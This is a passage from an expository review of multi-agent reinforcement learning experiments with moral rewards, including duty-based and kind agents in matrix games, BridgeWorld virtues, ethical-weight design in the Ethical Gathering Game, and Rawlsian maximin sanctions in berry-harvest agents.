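Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority reached the highest level of cooperation, about 70%. The kind majority reached that level early, dropped to about 60% around episode 9,000 when its members defected for a time, and recovered soon afterwards. The utilitarian majority stayed near 60% for the first 10,000 episodes and then rose. Both were stable from about episode 13,000.

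With a duty-based majority, cooperation settled at about 60%, although duty-based agents learned to cooperate almost always, and faster than any other type. The gap between populations arose because the duty-based agents mostly chose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which then defected on them. The number of reliable cooperators does not explain it, since all three populations contained ten agents of the utilitarian, duty-based and kind types.

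This choice follows from the reward formula. Agents in this experiment made 5% of their moves at random, and half of those were defections, so an agent that otherwise always cooperated still defected in 2.5% of its games. If such an agent was duty-based, it received a penalty of 5 for each defection against a partner whose last move was to cooperate, an average loss of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 per game, but no penalty if the partner's last move was to defect. The duty-based agent therefore does best by choosing partners who last defected, even though they exploit it.

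Two types of antisocial agent, anti-utilitarian and aggressive, collected especially high payoffs in the population with a duty-based majority. Duty-based agents had the lowest payoffs of all types across the experiment, but their moral rewards were high, so a designer who monitored only how well they met their norm would have judged them successful. Being exploited did not teach them to choose differently, because they did not learn from their own payoffs.

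Selfish agents mostly learned to defect, except in the population with an equality majority, where the lone selfish agent cooperated about 40% of the time. With a utilitarian majority, the selfish agent's cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training. The researchers link the higher figure to the equality agents, which also cooperated about 40% of the time. Because an equality agent does best by matching its partner, a selfish agent can gain future cooperation by cooperating now. Utilitarian and kind agents give it no such incentive, since they cooperate anyway.

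Equality agents never learned to cooperate fully. The population where they were the majority cooperated less than those with a utilitarian, kind or duty-based majority, and its cooperation fluctuated more from one episode to the next. It had the most equal payoffs, but its score on the equality formula stayed below 0.7, and mutual defection contributed as much to that score as mutual cooperation. The lowest payoff in a game, averaged over games, was high in this population, about 1.5 in those with a utilitarian or kind majority, and between 0.5 and 1 in the others.

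Partner choice did little to isolate defectors when most agents were selfish. Most types chose selfish agents about as often as any others. Partner choice works only if agents prefer cooperative partners, and several moral rewards don't create that preference. A kind agent, for instance, receives a reward of 5 for cooperating whether its partner is a defector or another kind agent.

### Does a cooperating agent follow a moral theory?

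Each agent in these experiments can only cooperate or defect, a choice that captures little of utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. In all three games of the pair study, cooperating raises the total payoff, never breaks the duty and counts as kind. Utilitarian, duty-based and kind agents behaved alike because their rewards all favored cooperation. Such an experiment can show that a reward produces cooperation, but not that one agent has learned utilitarian behavior and another has learned to respect a duty.

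A different game could distinguish the utilitarian agent from the kind one. If cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 3 and raised its opponent's by only 2, the utilitarian agent would defect and the kind agent would still cooperate. Partner choice also separated the duty-based agents from the others, but that difference came from a loophole in one formula. Few defenders of duty-based ethics would advise people to avoid breaking promises by dealing only with those they have promised nothing.

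Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue more generally, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, that moral terms apply to a reinforcement learner's policy only if a separate moral reward function supplies the standard for judging it. They do not discuss these experiments, but the agents meet that condition because each moral reward is distinct from the game's payoff. It is therefore meaningful to call the kind agent's cooperation right by the standard of its own reward.

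Their second point is harder to answer. Moral reasons come in different kinds, and a single number can represent only one. Their example is someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner but comes across a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise still counts, which is why an apology is due afterwards. A duty-based agent whose reward is either −5 or 0 cannot represent a duty that something more important has overridden. The mixed agent combines two considerations, but it adds them with fixed weights before learning, so it learns only from the sum.

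Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) raise a related objection about virtue in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a virtue as a stable disposition that persists when partners, incentives or contexts change, and propose testing for it by swapping an agent's partners or reversing its incentives after training. The pair experiments could not show such stability because every agent started from scratch with one opponent and one game. The population experiments come closer because each agent met many kinds of partner, but its moral reward stayed the same throughout, and a kind agent might soon stop being kind if that reward ended.

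Tennant and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their agents implement "very simplified forms of ethical systems" and presented the work mainly as a method on which others could build. In 2024 they called their populations "a stark simplification of reality". A reward that fits on one line also makes faults easier to find. One can trace the duty-based agents' odd choice of partners to a single missing condition, which would be much harder to spot in a reward with many terms. The researchers later used similar moral rewards to train language models.

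### Courage, generosity and honesty in BridgeWorld

In the matrix games, an agent cannot be too kind, because every act of cooperation raises the total payoff. Aristotle thought of a virtue as a mean between two faults, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) describes a simulation in which too much of a virtue can be fatal.

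In the BridgeWorld simulation, 100 agents live on an island without food. Food grows on one of four surrounding islands, and its location changes every four days. An agent that crosses to the right island collects 1.25 units, and every agent eats 1 unit a day. An agent that always had to guess would collect about 0.31 units a day on average (1.25 / 4) and would eventually starve. Each crossing also carries a 10% risk of falling into the water, where only another agent can save it.

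Each agent faces three moral choices: whether to tell others where the food is or lie, whether to try to rescue a drowning agent or ignore it, and whether to give food to a hungry agent or refuse. Its actions depend on three numbers between −1 and 1, for honesty, courage and generosity. The agent learns by shifting these numbers up or down with experience, which makes it much simpler than a deep network.

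The rescue rule turns Aristotle's mean into arithmetic. The strength of the current, s, is a random number between −1 and 1, and an agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than s. The attempt succeeds with probability (1 − s)/2. If it fails, the rescuer drowns as well. Leaving aside other possible rescuers, the expected number of lives saved is

(1 − s)/2 − (1 + s)/2 = −s

An attempt therefore helps the group, on average, only if s is negative. An agent with a courage of 0 attempts exactly the rescues where s is negative. An agent with a courage of 1 attempts every rescue, and one with a courage of −1 attempts none.

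Stenseke compared agents that learned from several different aims. Selfish agents earned a reward for refusing to help. Agents with the praise-and-blame aim learned from the reactions of others, who praised every rescue, gift and true answer and blamed the opposite actions. A third aim combined selfishness and selflessness. For each aim, Stenseke also tested a version in which an agent could copy the virtues of a moral exemplar, a more successful agent with the same aim. Agents in a baseline condition did not learn. In every condition, new agents replaced the dead and usually inherited the average virtues of two others, so populations also evolved.

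The table gives the death rate after 1,000 days, averaged over ten runs. The units are arbitrary.

| Aim | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.45 | – |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish–selfless hybrid | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The hybrid's death rate was 39% lower than the selfish agents'. Praise and blame did only slightly better than no learning, because they encouraged reckless rescues and gifts that agents could not spare. Without learning, evolution removed the most self-sacrificing agents, which tended to die before they could pass on their virtues. Average courage fell to −0.45 and average generosity to −0.28. Copying a successful agent helped only if the aim was good. Among selfish agents, it spread selfishness and raised the death rate by about a third.

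Praising every act of help resembles the kindness reward of Tennant and colleagues. BridgeWorld shows that such a reward ignores whether the help is worth the sacrifice, a weakness that the matrix games cannot reveal. However, all agents in a BridgeWorld population had the same aim, so Stenseke did not test whether selfish agents would exploit those with the hybrid aim. Results from the mixed populations studied in 2024 suggest that they might.

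Stenseke considers the objection that these agents are consequentialists in disguise, since they learn from the results of their actions. He replies that outcomes guide the learning, but the agent's character produces the action. This is true of BridgeWorld, where an agent acts on its courage and the current without calculating how many lives a rescue would save. But it is equally true of any trained policy, including that of a selfish agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If acting from a learned disposition were enough for virtue, every reinforcement learner would be virtuous to some degree. The better agents in BridgeWorld are different because of the aim that Stenseke gave them.

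He is more cautious about the measure of success. No agent can observe the whole population's death rate, and that rate doesn't measure equality, freedom, respect or justice. Judging agents this way also assumes that morality exists to solve problems of cooperation among self-interested individuals, which he calls one of several possible explanations of morality.

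## The Ethical Gathering Game: setting rewards so that independent agents learn to help

Tennant and colleagues replaced the game's payoffs with moral rewards. If an agent instead keeps its own goal and also earns an ethical reward, it will help others only if that reward has enough weight. The weights in the social preferences described earlier mostly came from trial and error. Since 2020, a group of researchers in and around Barcelona has been developing a way to calculate the weight, which they test mainly on a game about giving away surplus food.

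### Surplus apples and a donation box

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) introduced the Ethical Gathering Game. It resembles Gathering, but the agents have no beam, and each needs a certain number of apples to survive. Efficient agents soon have more than they need, while inefficient agents usually fall short. Any agent can put an apple into a donation box of limited size or take one out. The inefficient agents have nothing to offer in return, so an efficient agent that cares only about its own reward never donates.

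Each agent has an individual reward and a separate ethical reward, which expresses the value of beneficence.

| Event | Individual reward | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|
| A step with too few apples to survive | −1 | 0 |
| Getting an apple | +1 | 0 |
| Donating a surplus apple while the box has room | −1 | +0.7 |
| Taking an apple from the box despite having enough | +1 | −1 |

With an ethical weight of w, donating a surplus apple changes the agent's total reward by 0.7w − 1. The agent therefore loses 0.3 per donation at a weight of 1, breaks even at about 1.43, and gains 0.4 at a weight of 2. The weights that the researchers found were all above the break-even point, probably because donating uses a step in which the agent could have moved towards another apple.

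The ethical reward depends only on the agent's own apples, its own action and the state of the box, so the agent does not need to know what the others earn. It would need that information if its reward were based on a social preference.

### Designing the environment instead of the agent

The researchers describe their approach as designing an ethical environment. They use the ethical weight to combine each agent's two rewards into one, and each agent then uses an ordinary algorithm to learn from this total.

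Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues could instead have built agents that handle both rewards and always put the ethical one first. Researchers call this ordering lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. They object that a designer can't count on other people's agents to rank the rewards this way. When they trained two lexicographic agents that put the ethical reward first, both survived. When such agents put the individual reward first, they left the donation box unused and only the efficient one survived.

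The aim is for agents to learn a best-ethical equilibrium. In an ethical equilibrium, no agent can earn more ethical reward by changing only its own policy. In a best-ethical equilibrium, it also can't earn more individual reward that way unless it gives up some ethical reward. Agents that fill the box and then stand idle could be in an ethical equilibrium, but not in a best-ethical one, because they could keep picking apples for themselves.

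A very large weight on the ethical reward would make almost any agent put ethics first, but the goal is to find the smallest weight that works. Ethical rewards may cost the designer something once the agents are in use, and large ones can also destabilize deep learning and lead agents to neglect their own goals.

### Rubbish in the street

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, began with a simpler problem, the game mentioned earlier in which agents find rubbish on the way to their goals. An agent can push the rubbish aside at once, even if the rubbish hits the other agent, or take the time to push it into a bin.

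The expected returns are 5.45 each if neither agent is civil and 5.30 each if both are. If only one is civil, it gets 4.37 and the other gets 6.38. An agent therefore gains 1.08 by being uncivil, whatever the other does. Unlike cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, civility leaves both agents worse off when both choose it, so the reason to prefer it has to come from outside the game's payoffs.

The researchers call a game a sequential moral dilemma if ethical behavior is possible but at least one Nash equilibrium is unethical. They add a fine for breaking a norm and a reward for praiseworthy acts, and make these large enough that a civil agent's worst possible return is higher than an uncivil agent's best. An uncivil policy is then never the best response, whatever the other agents do, so every Nash equilibrium is civil. In this game, they used a fine of 10 for throwing rubbish at the other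 agent and a reward of 10 for putting rubbish in the bin.

They trained pairs of Q-learning agents 300 times under each set of rewards.

| Rewards | Episodes in which an agent got hurt | Episodes in which the rubbish ended up in the bin | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual only | 63% | 13% | 3.68 |
| With the fine | 0% | 45% | 4.05 |
| With the fine and the reward | 0% | 100% | 4.08 |

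The fine was enough to stop the violence, but to get the street clean, the agents also needed a reward for doing something the norm did not require. The Ethical Gathering Game likewise penalizes needless taking and rewards giving.

Many other pairs of values would have worked in the rubbish game, and checking the condition takes a lot of computation in a larger game. The 2020 solution shows that suitable rewards exist, but it gives little help in choosing rewards that are no larger than necessary.

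### A guaranteed weight for two agents

The 2023 method calculates the smallest sufficient weight and includes a proof that a sufficient weight exists. The proof assumes that each agent has an ethical policy that is best whatever the other agents do. This policy must earn the most ethical reward possible and, among the policies that do so, the most individual reward.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that the Ethical Gathering Game meets this requirement. An agent should gather apples from the ground or the box until it has enough, donate its surplus while the box has room, and then keep gathering from the ground. The other agent's behavior affects how often these situations arise, but not what the agent should do in them.

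The proof compares this policy with unethical ones, each of which earns less ethical reward in at least one situation. A high enough weight makes an unethical policy worse overall in that situation. A finite game has a finite number of policies that choose one fixed action in each situation, so the designer can rule out all the unethical ones among them by using the highest weight needed to rule out any one.

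The researchers find the smallest sufficient weight by fixing one agent's policy at the ethical one and calculating how much weight the other agent needs to behave ethically too. When the box has room for five apples, the less efficient agent needs a weight of 2.6 and the more efficient one needs 1.6. Both agents share a single weight, so it must be 2.6. This shortcut works only if a weight that is sufficient with an ethical partner is also sufficient with any other partner. The researchers again argue informally that this holds for this game.

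The researchers tested the result on a map of 4 × 3 squares, where each agent needed ten apples to survive. The two agents learned independently with tabular Q-learning, then played 50 test games for each box size.

| Box size | Ethical weight | Apples of the less efficient agent | Apples of the more efficient agent | Apples left in the box | Games in which both survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
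| No ethical rewards | 0 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5 | 100% |
| 15 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% |

With the ethical rewards, the less efficient agent survived at every box size. The total number of apples hardly changed, so the agents were dividing about the same harvest differently. With the largest box, the less efficient agent began to donate too once it had enough.

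The researchers report that larger boxes reduced inequality. The Gini coefficient, scaled to reach 1 when one agent has everything, fell from 0.28 with the smallest box to 0.08 with the largest. But the poorer agent ended up with fewer apples, 12.4 instead of 15.5. The gap narrowed because both agents put apples into a box where nobody needed them any more.

The guarantee is hard to extend to larger games because it assumes that agents see the whole map and that the designer can calculate the best policies exactly. Even on this small map, the researchers had to simplify what the agents observed, for example by recording only whether an agent had no apples, too few, exactly enough or a surplus. These simplifications reduced the number of states from more than five million to 18,432.

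### One weight search with numbers

*Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaced the exact calculations with deep learning. The map had 16 × 32 squares and five agents, each of which saw only a 9 × 9 area. Agents 3 and 5 were efficient, while the other three often lost the apples they tried to pick. Each agent needed 15 apples to survive, and the box held ten.

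The method starts with a reference policy, an example of the ethical behavior that the final environment should produce. To get one, the researchers trained all five agents with independent PPO and an ethical weight of 10. They also trained a group with a weight of 0. The results for agent 5 follow.

| Training weight | Individual return | Ethical return | Games in which all five survived |
|---|---|---|---|
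| 0 | −125.33 | −0.28 | 0% |
| 10 | −164.65 | 15.33 | 100% |

The individual returns are negative mainly because an agent loses 1 at every step until it has enough apples. In the ethical group, Agent 5 gave up about 39 points of individual return and gained almost 16 points of ethical return.

For any weight w, agent 5's total return is −164.65 + 15.33w in the ethical group and −125.33 − 0.28w in the selfish group. These are two straight lines, and they cross where

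−164.65 + 15.33w = −125.33 − 0.28w

15.61w = 39.32

w ≈ 2.5

Above this weight, agent 5 does better in the ethical group. The same calculation for agent 3 gives about 2.1. The inefficient agents need no incentive because their individual returns are already higher when others help them. Agent 1's return, for example, rises from −499 to −320. The method takes the highest weight that any agent needs and adds a small margin, so the researchers tried 2.6.

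They then trained a new group at this weight. All five agents survived in every game, and the group did not take a single apple from the box needlessly in 1,000 games. Agent 5's ethical return was 15.95, about the same as before, but its individual return rose to −138.02. At a weight of 2.6, its total return was

−138.02 + 2.6 × 15.95 ≈ −96.6

The policy learned with a weight of 10 would have yielded about −124.8 at the new, smaller weight, so the change let agent 5 look after itself better while giving as much.

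If the new group had been less ethical than the reference, the method would have calculated another crossing point and trained again with a higher weight, but one round was enough here. An earlier version of the work, *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2024), also covered a map half the size with three agents. The search found a weight of 2.8 for that map, again after one round.

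The crossing point is a good guess, but it doesn't prove an equilibrium. It compares a group in which everyone helps with one in which nobody does, while an equilibrium depends on what happens when a single agent stops helping. If agent 5 stopped donating while agent 3 continued, agent 5's return would probably differ from its return in the selfish group, because the other agents would behave differently. Training at the new weight is a better test, since agent 5 could have learned to stop donating and did not. A direct test would keep the other four policies fixed and train only agent 5 to maximize its return.

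Deep learning also removes the guarantee. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that independent PPO may settle on policies that are only close to an equilibrium. Each agent might then gain a little by changing its policy, and the method does not calculate how much.

### Binary search and the five-agent experiment

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues presented a different way to carry out both steps in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (ECAI 2025). They tested it with five agents in two environments, one with two efficient agents and the other with four. An efficient agent had an 85% chance of picking an apple that it reached, and an inefficient one had 15%. Each agent needed 40 apples to survive a game of 500 steps, and the box held 15. There were more than 10⁶⁴ possible states, too many for the exact method of 2023.

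To get a reference policy, the researchers used lexicographic PPO instead of guessing a weight that was surely large enough, as they had previously. This algorithm first trains a policy for the ethical return, then also raises the individual return, with a penalty if the ethical return falls too far below the best level reached. It adjusts the penalty's strength during training, so nobody has to set a fixed exchange rate between the two rewards. In the bachelor's thesis *Lexicographic Proximal Policy Optimization for Ethical Multi-Agent Learning*, Torquet Luna (2024) had already given each agent its own copy of this algorithm in a small Ethical Gathering Game. The agents learned ethical policies similar to those from ordinary independent PPO. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues developed a version with centralized training.

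They then used binary search to look for the smallest weight between 0 and 10 that succeeded. A weight succeeded if a group trained with it earned a total ethical return within 4 points of the reference policy's. At each step, they trained a group with the weight halfway between the highest known failure and the lowest known success.

With two efficient agents, weights of 5 and 2.5 succeeded, but 1.25, 1.875, 2.19 and 2.34 failed. The gap between 2.34 and 2.5 was smaller than 0.2, so the search stopped and the researchers chose 2.5. With four efficient agents, they chose 1.72. Weights of 5 or more lowered individual returns and hardly raised ethical returns.

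The weight was probably lower with four efficient agents because each one had to give less. An efficient agent's ethical return was about 7 in that environment, compared with almost 18 when only two agents could help three others. A weight is therefore specific to a population. If two of the four efficient agents lost their skill, a weight of 1.72 would no longer be enough, because even 2.34 was too low in the search with two efficient agents.

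The design took a reported 420 million training steps. Six search runs averaging 70 million steps add up to that total, so it appears to exclude the reference policies, which took another 80 million. The method with crossing lines needed only three training runs of 40 million steps each on its large map. Binary search is slower here, but it chooses the next weight without comparing groups.

All training up to this point was centralized, with the agents in each group sharing networks and a central critic. For the final test, new agents trained in the finished environments with independent PPO, each with its own actor and critic. The table compares them with the reference policy over 2,000 test games.

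| Result | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical weight | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| All five survived, no ethical rewards | 10% | 66% |
| All five survived, reference policy | 100% | 99% |
| All five survived, independent agents | 100% | 98% |
| Average individual return of efficient agents: reference policy | 26.3 | 18.8 |
| Average individual return of efficient agents: independent agents | 26.7 | 19.9 |
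| Average individual return of inefficient agents: reference policy | −7.8 | −7.9 |
| Average individual return of inefficient agents: independent agents | −9.8 | −18.1 |

The efficient agents donated their surplus, and agents took apples from the box only when they had too few. The weight found with centrally trained agents also worked for agents that learned alone, which was not certain in advance. These results are strong evidence that agents can learn to help without central training once the rewards are right.

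Mayoral-Macau and colleagues write that the independent agents achieved better individual returns than the reference policy, but on average only the efficient ones did. The efficient agents had learned to pick apples faster, which left fewer for the others. The sum of all five agents' individual returns fell from 29.1 to 24.0 in the environment with two efficient agents, and from 67.2 to 60.4 in the one with four. The only inefficient agent in the second environment lost the most. It nearly always survived, but it probably spent much longer short of apples, which the survival rate doesn't measure.

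The success test for weights can miss such changes too, because it adds up the ethical returns of the whole group. The one inefficient agent's ethical return fell from 0.83 under the reference policy to 0 among the independent agents, but the group's total still rose because the four efficient agents made small gains.

### How much the environment can promise

The 2020 solution made every Nash equilibrium ethical, but the 2025 definition of an ethical environment requires only that at least one equilibrium be best-ethical. There may be others in which nobody helps, and independent learners may end up in one, much as they did in the hunting game. In the 2023 version, the proof offered some protection, because an agent has no reason to wait for the others if its policy is best whatever they do. The deep learning version lacks that protection, and its agents happened to learn the ethical policies.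 The trained agents behaved reliably in 2,000 test games, but those games don't measure how often a new round of training would produce such agents.

The researchers also want their environments to work with any learning algorithm. In the ECAI experiment, they tested only independent PPO, which is closely related to the algorithm they used in the search. Choosing the smallest sufficient weight leaves little margin for agents that learn differently. For example, an agent that discounts the future more heavily might need a higher weight.

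Someone also has to write the ethical reward, and calculating the weight cannot correct a mistake in it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that the reward they start from is correct, but they warn that agents would pursue a wrong or malicious one just as readily. They recommend that an ethics expert oversee the design.

Even rescaling the ethical rewards can matter, although the 2023 paper includes a theorem that it leaves the ethical policies unchanged. As an example, the researchers write that donating could earn 2.34 instead of 0.7 with the same result. This seems to be wrong. Suppose an agent has a surplus and the box is full. It can take an apple, for an ethical reward of −1, and donate it again at the next step. With a reward of 0.7 for donating, it loses 0.3 each time. With 2.34, it gains 1.34, or 0.87 after the discount factor of 0.8 that the researchers used. An agent that put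 the ethical reward first would then keep taking apples out and putting them back. The theorem assumes that a single policy can both avoid all penalties and collect the most praise, which is false when the box is full.

The reward of 0.7 avoids this loophole, but agents still receive it for donating apples whether or not anyone needs them, so the largest box in the two-agent game ended up with almost 15 unused apples. The agents learned to keep a box full, which helps the needy in this game because they can take what they lack. The same agents would keep filling the box even if the inefficient agents could not reach it.

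So far, the method covers one value in one family of games. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues left aligning agents with several values at once to future work.

Designing the environment also depends on who controls the rewards. In these experiments, the researchers wrote the whole reward function and every agent learned from it. Companies that train their own agents can leave out the ethical term, just as they could decline to use a lexicographic algorithm. The environment can influence such agents only through something their owners already want, such as money. The ethical reward would then have to be an actual subsidy for donating, which somebody would have to pay, and a fine for needless taking. The designer could use the smallest sufficient weight to estimate roughly how large the subsidy has to be.

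## Harvesting agents that protect the worst-off

In the Ethical Gathering Game, agents earned their ethical reward for donating an apple whether or not anyone needed it. A reward tied to the worst-off member of the group avoids this, because giving to an agent that already has enough earns nothing extra. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, used such a reward to train agents they call RAWL·E, after the philosopher John Rawls.

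### The maximin principle

Maximin means making the lowest outcome as high as possible. If three people can divide a harvest as 10, 10 and 10, as 30, 15 and 12, or as 60, 40 and 8, maximin selects the second division because the person with the least gets 12, even though the third has by far the largest total. Rawls argued that people would choose this principle if they had to agree on the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it.

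Arrow (1973) points out in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* that Rawls's principles apply to the choice of social institutions, not to each separate allocation of goods. RAWL·E agents instead apply Rawls's maximin principle to single actions, such as throwing a berry to a neighbor.

Woodgate and colleagues chose a philosophical principle because agents that learn what is right by copying common behavior can copy its injustices. If most agents in a group ignore a hungry neighbor, an agent that imitates them learns to do the same.

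### How an agent sanctions itself

A RAWL·E agent learns with a deep Q-network and observes the well-being of every agent in the group. Well-being is the number of steps that an agent could survive on its health and the berries in its bag:

well-being = (health + berries carried × health gained per berry) / health lost per step

After each action, the agent checks whether the lowest well-being in the group has changed. It adds 0.4 to its reward if the minimum rose, subtracts 0.4 if it fell, and adds nothing if it stayed the same. Woodgate and colleagues call this a self-directed sanction because it affects only the agent that issues it, unlike a punishment from another agent. They liken the positive sanction to happiness from helping and the negative one to guilt.

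Suppose agents A, B and C have well-being scores of 14, 9 and 4, and a berry adds 3 steps of life. It is A's turn, and A has a berry. The table leaves out the small loss of health at each step.

| A's action | A | B | C | Lowest | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before acting) | 14 | 9 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Throw the berry to C | 11 | 9 | 7 | 7 | +0.4 |
| Throw the berry to B | 11 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
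| Eat the berry | 14 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Eating doesn't change A's well-being because the berry only moves from A's bag to A's health. If C had a berry and threw it to B, C's well-being would drop to 1 and C would receive a sanction of −0.4.

The environment also rewards a RAWL·E agent with 0.5 for throwing a berry and 0.8 for eating one. A therefore gets 0.9 for feeding C, 0.8 for eating and 0.5 for feeding B. An ordinary learner in the same position would get 1 for eating and 0.5 for either throw.

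The paper gives two conflicting definitions of the negative sanction. In the formula, the agent loses 0.4 only if the minimum falls. In the description of the experiments, it loses 0.4 whenever it could have raised the minimum and did something else, so A would get only 0.4 for eating. The first rule penalizes harming the worst-off, while the second is much stricter and penalizes every missed chance to help them. It is unclear which rule produced the results.

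### Two harvests and a list of norms

Woodgate and colleagues tested groups of four agents on grids that start with 12 berries. An agent picks up berries where it stands, and it can move, eat a berry, or throw one to another agent anywhere on the grid. A new berry grows at a random place whenever an agent eats one. An agent whose health reaches zero dies, and an episode ends after 50 steps or when all four are dead.

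In the capabilities harvest, only tall agents can see the berries in trees, and only short agents can see the berries on the ground. In the allotment harvest, each agent can pick only from its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others, so an agent can work as hard as its neighbors and still not have enough to eat.

The agents also record their behavior as if-then rules. For example, one rule is that an agent with high health and a medium number of berries throws a berry if a neighbor's well-being is low. Each agent scores a rule by multiplying how often it has used the rule by the reward the rule brought, with older rules counting for less. It regularly deletes the lowest-scoring rules if the list is too long. A rule becomes a norm when at least 90% of the agents have it, which in a group of four means all of them.

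This lets people read part of what the networks have learned. In the capabilities harvest, for example, RAWL·E groups developed the general norm of throwing berries when in high health, whereas the sharing norms of ordinary learners covered narrower circumstances. But the norms do not influence what the agents do. The network chooses every action and the rules only record it, so an agent suffers no penalty for breaking a norm.

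### Results over 2,000 episodes

The comparison group consisted of ordinary deep Q-learners, which also earned 0.5 for throwing a berry but had no sanctions. Each kind of group played 2,000 test episodes in each scenario. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Capabilities: ordinary | Capabilities: RAWL·E | Allotments: ordinary | Allotments: RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
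| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Length of episode in steps | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

With RAWL·E agents, the lowest well-being in the allotment harvest rose by half and inequality fell by half. These agents also used sharing norms more often than ordinary learners did, about 42 times against 26 in the allotment harvest and 27 against 15 in the capabilities harvest. Woodgate and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in the capabilities harvest to crowding, because agents there had to get around one another to reach berries.

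The evidence is weaker for berries eaten, since neither the total nor the number eaten by the hungriest agent differed significantly between the groups. The gain in well-being was probably larger because berries still in an agent's bag also count towards it. RAWL·E agents also earned a reward for raising well-being, so berries eaten are a more independent test.

The gains in survival were statistically significant, but negligible by the researchers' own scale of effect sizes. They also say little about the worst-off, since an episode continues until the last agent dies. A group in which three agents starve early and one survives gets the full 50 steps. (The printed health settings must contain an error, because they would let an agent live for 500 steps without eating, yet some groups died out within 50.)

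The groups also differed in their rewards for harvesting and eating. To keep RAWL·E agents from simply earning more reward, Woodgate and colleagues lowered their reward for finding or eating a berry from 1 to 0.8 but left the reward for throwing at 0.5. This makes sharing relatively more attractive even without a sanction. In the example above, A would get 1 for eating at the old rate, more than the 0.9 for feeding C. A third group with the lower rewards and no sanctions would have shown how much of the improvement came from maximin.

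### What each agent must know about the others

To calculate the sanction, an agent needs to know every agent's well-being, which the simulation supplies along with the contents of each agent's bag. Outside a simulation, agents would have to infer this information or ask for it, and Woodgate and colleagues tested neither. If asked, an agent that wanted more berries could falsely claim to be starving. The self-referenced estimates described earlier might help, but they work best when agents have similar needs and abilities, and the allotment and capabilities harvests are designed to make agents unequal.

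Maximin requires less information than adding up everyone's welfare. As Arrow observes, a utilitarian needs to know how much one person's gain is worth compared with another's loss, whereas maximin requires only a ranking of who is better or worse off. The fixed sanction of 0.4 preserves this advantage because it depends only on whether the minimum rose, so squaring every well-being figure in the example would not change the sanctions.

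The drawback is that a tiny improvement earns as much as a large one. If two actions each raise the minimum by 1 and a third lowers it by 2, the sanctions across the group add up to +0.4, even though the minimum has not changed overall.

A ranking also requires a common scale. Arrow gives the example of a person with hemophilia who needs expensive treatment to be as secure as others, so the same income would not make that person as well off as they are. In the harvests, all agents lose health at the same rate. If C lost health twice as fast, A would have to know that to judge how badly off C was.

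The sanction does not depend on why an agent is worst off. According to *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls meant the least advantaged among people who do their share of the work, and thought that those who could work but refused had to support themselves. An agent that never foraged would soon have the lowest well-being, and RAWL·E agents would earn 0.4 each time they raised the minimum by feeding it. The experiments did not include such a free rider, because all four agents in a group learned from the same rewards.

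Judging each step separately creates a further problem in games where help takes time. Cleaning the river in Clean Up raises nobody's well-being at that moment, and the positive sanction later goes to whichever agent is acting when the apples grow and the minimum rises. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) instead applies maximin to each agent's total return. In that work, an automated researcher rewrites the instructions for a language model that programs the agents. With maximin as its goal, it instructed the model to rotate the cleaning job and never assign it permanently. It gave the example of eight agents that earn 200 each while two lose 100 each, which makes the average return 140 but the lowest −100.

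### When maximin gives bad advice

The economist John Harsanyi objected that maximin gives the worst-off absolute priority, however little they gain and however much others lose. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines two patients with pneumonia when there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient, but Harsanyi thinks it should go to the otherwise healthy patient, who would benefit much more.

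The same thing can happen when A, B and C have well-being of 14, 9 and 4. Suppose A can either raise C's well-being by 1 or raise its own and B's by 10 each. The first option earns a sanction of +0.4 and the second earns nothing, although it adds 20 to total well-being.

Rawls replied to such objections that these conflicts would not occur in practice, because in a just society the prospects of the better-off and the worst-off rise together. Arrow answers that maximin and utilitarianism would then recommend the same policies, so there would be little reason to prefer one to the other. The berry harvests can't settle this dispute, because a berry adds the same amount to anyone's well-being, so throwing one to the worst-off agent doesn't reduce the group's total well-being.

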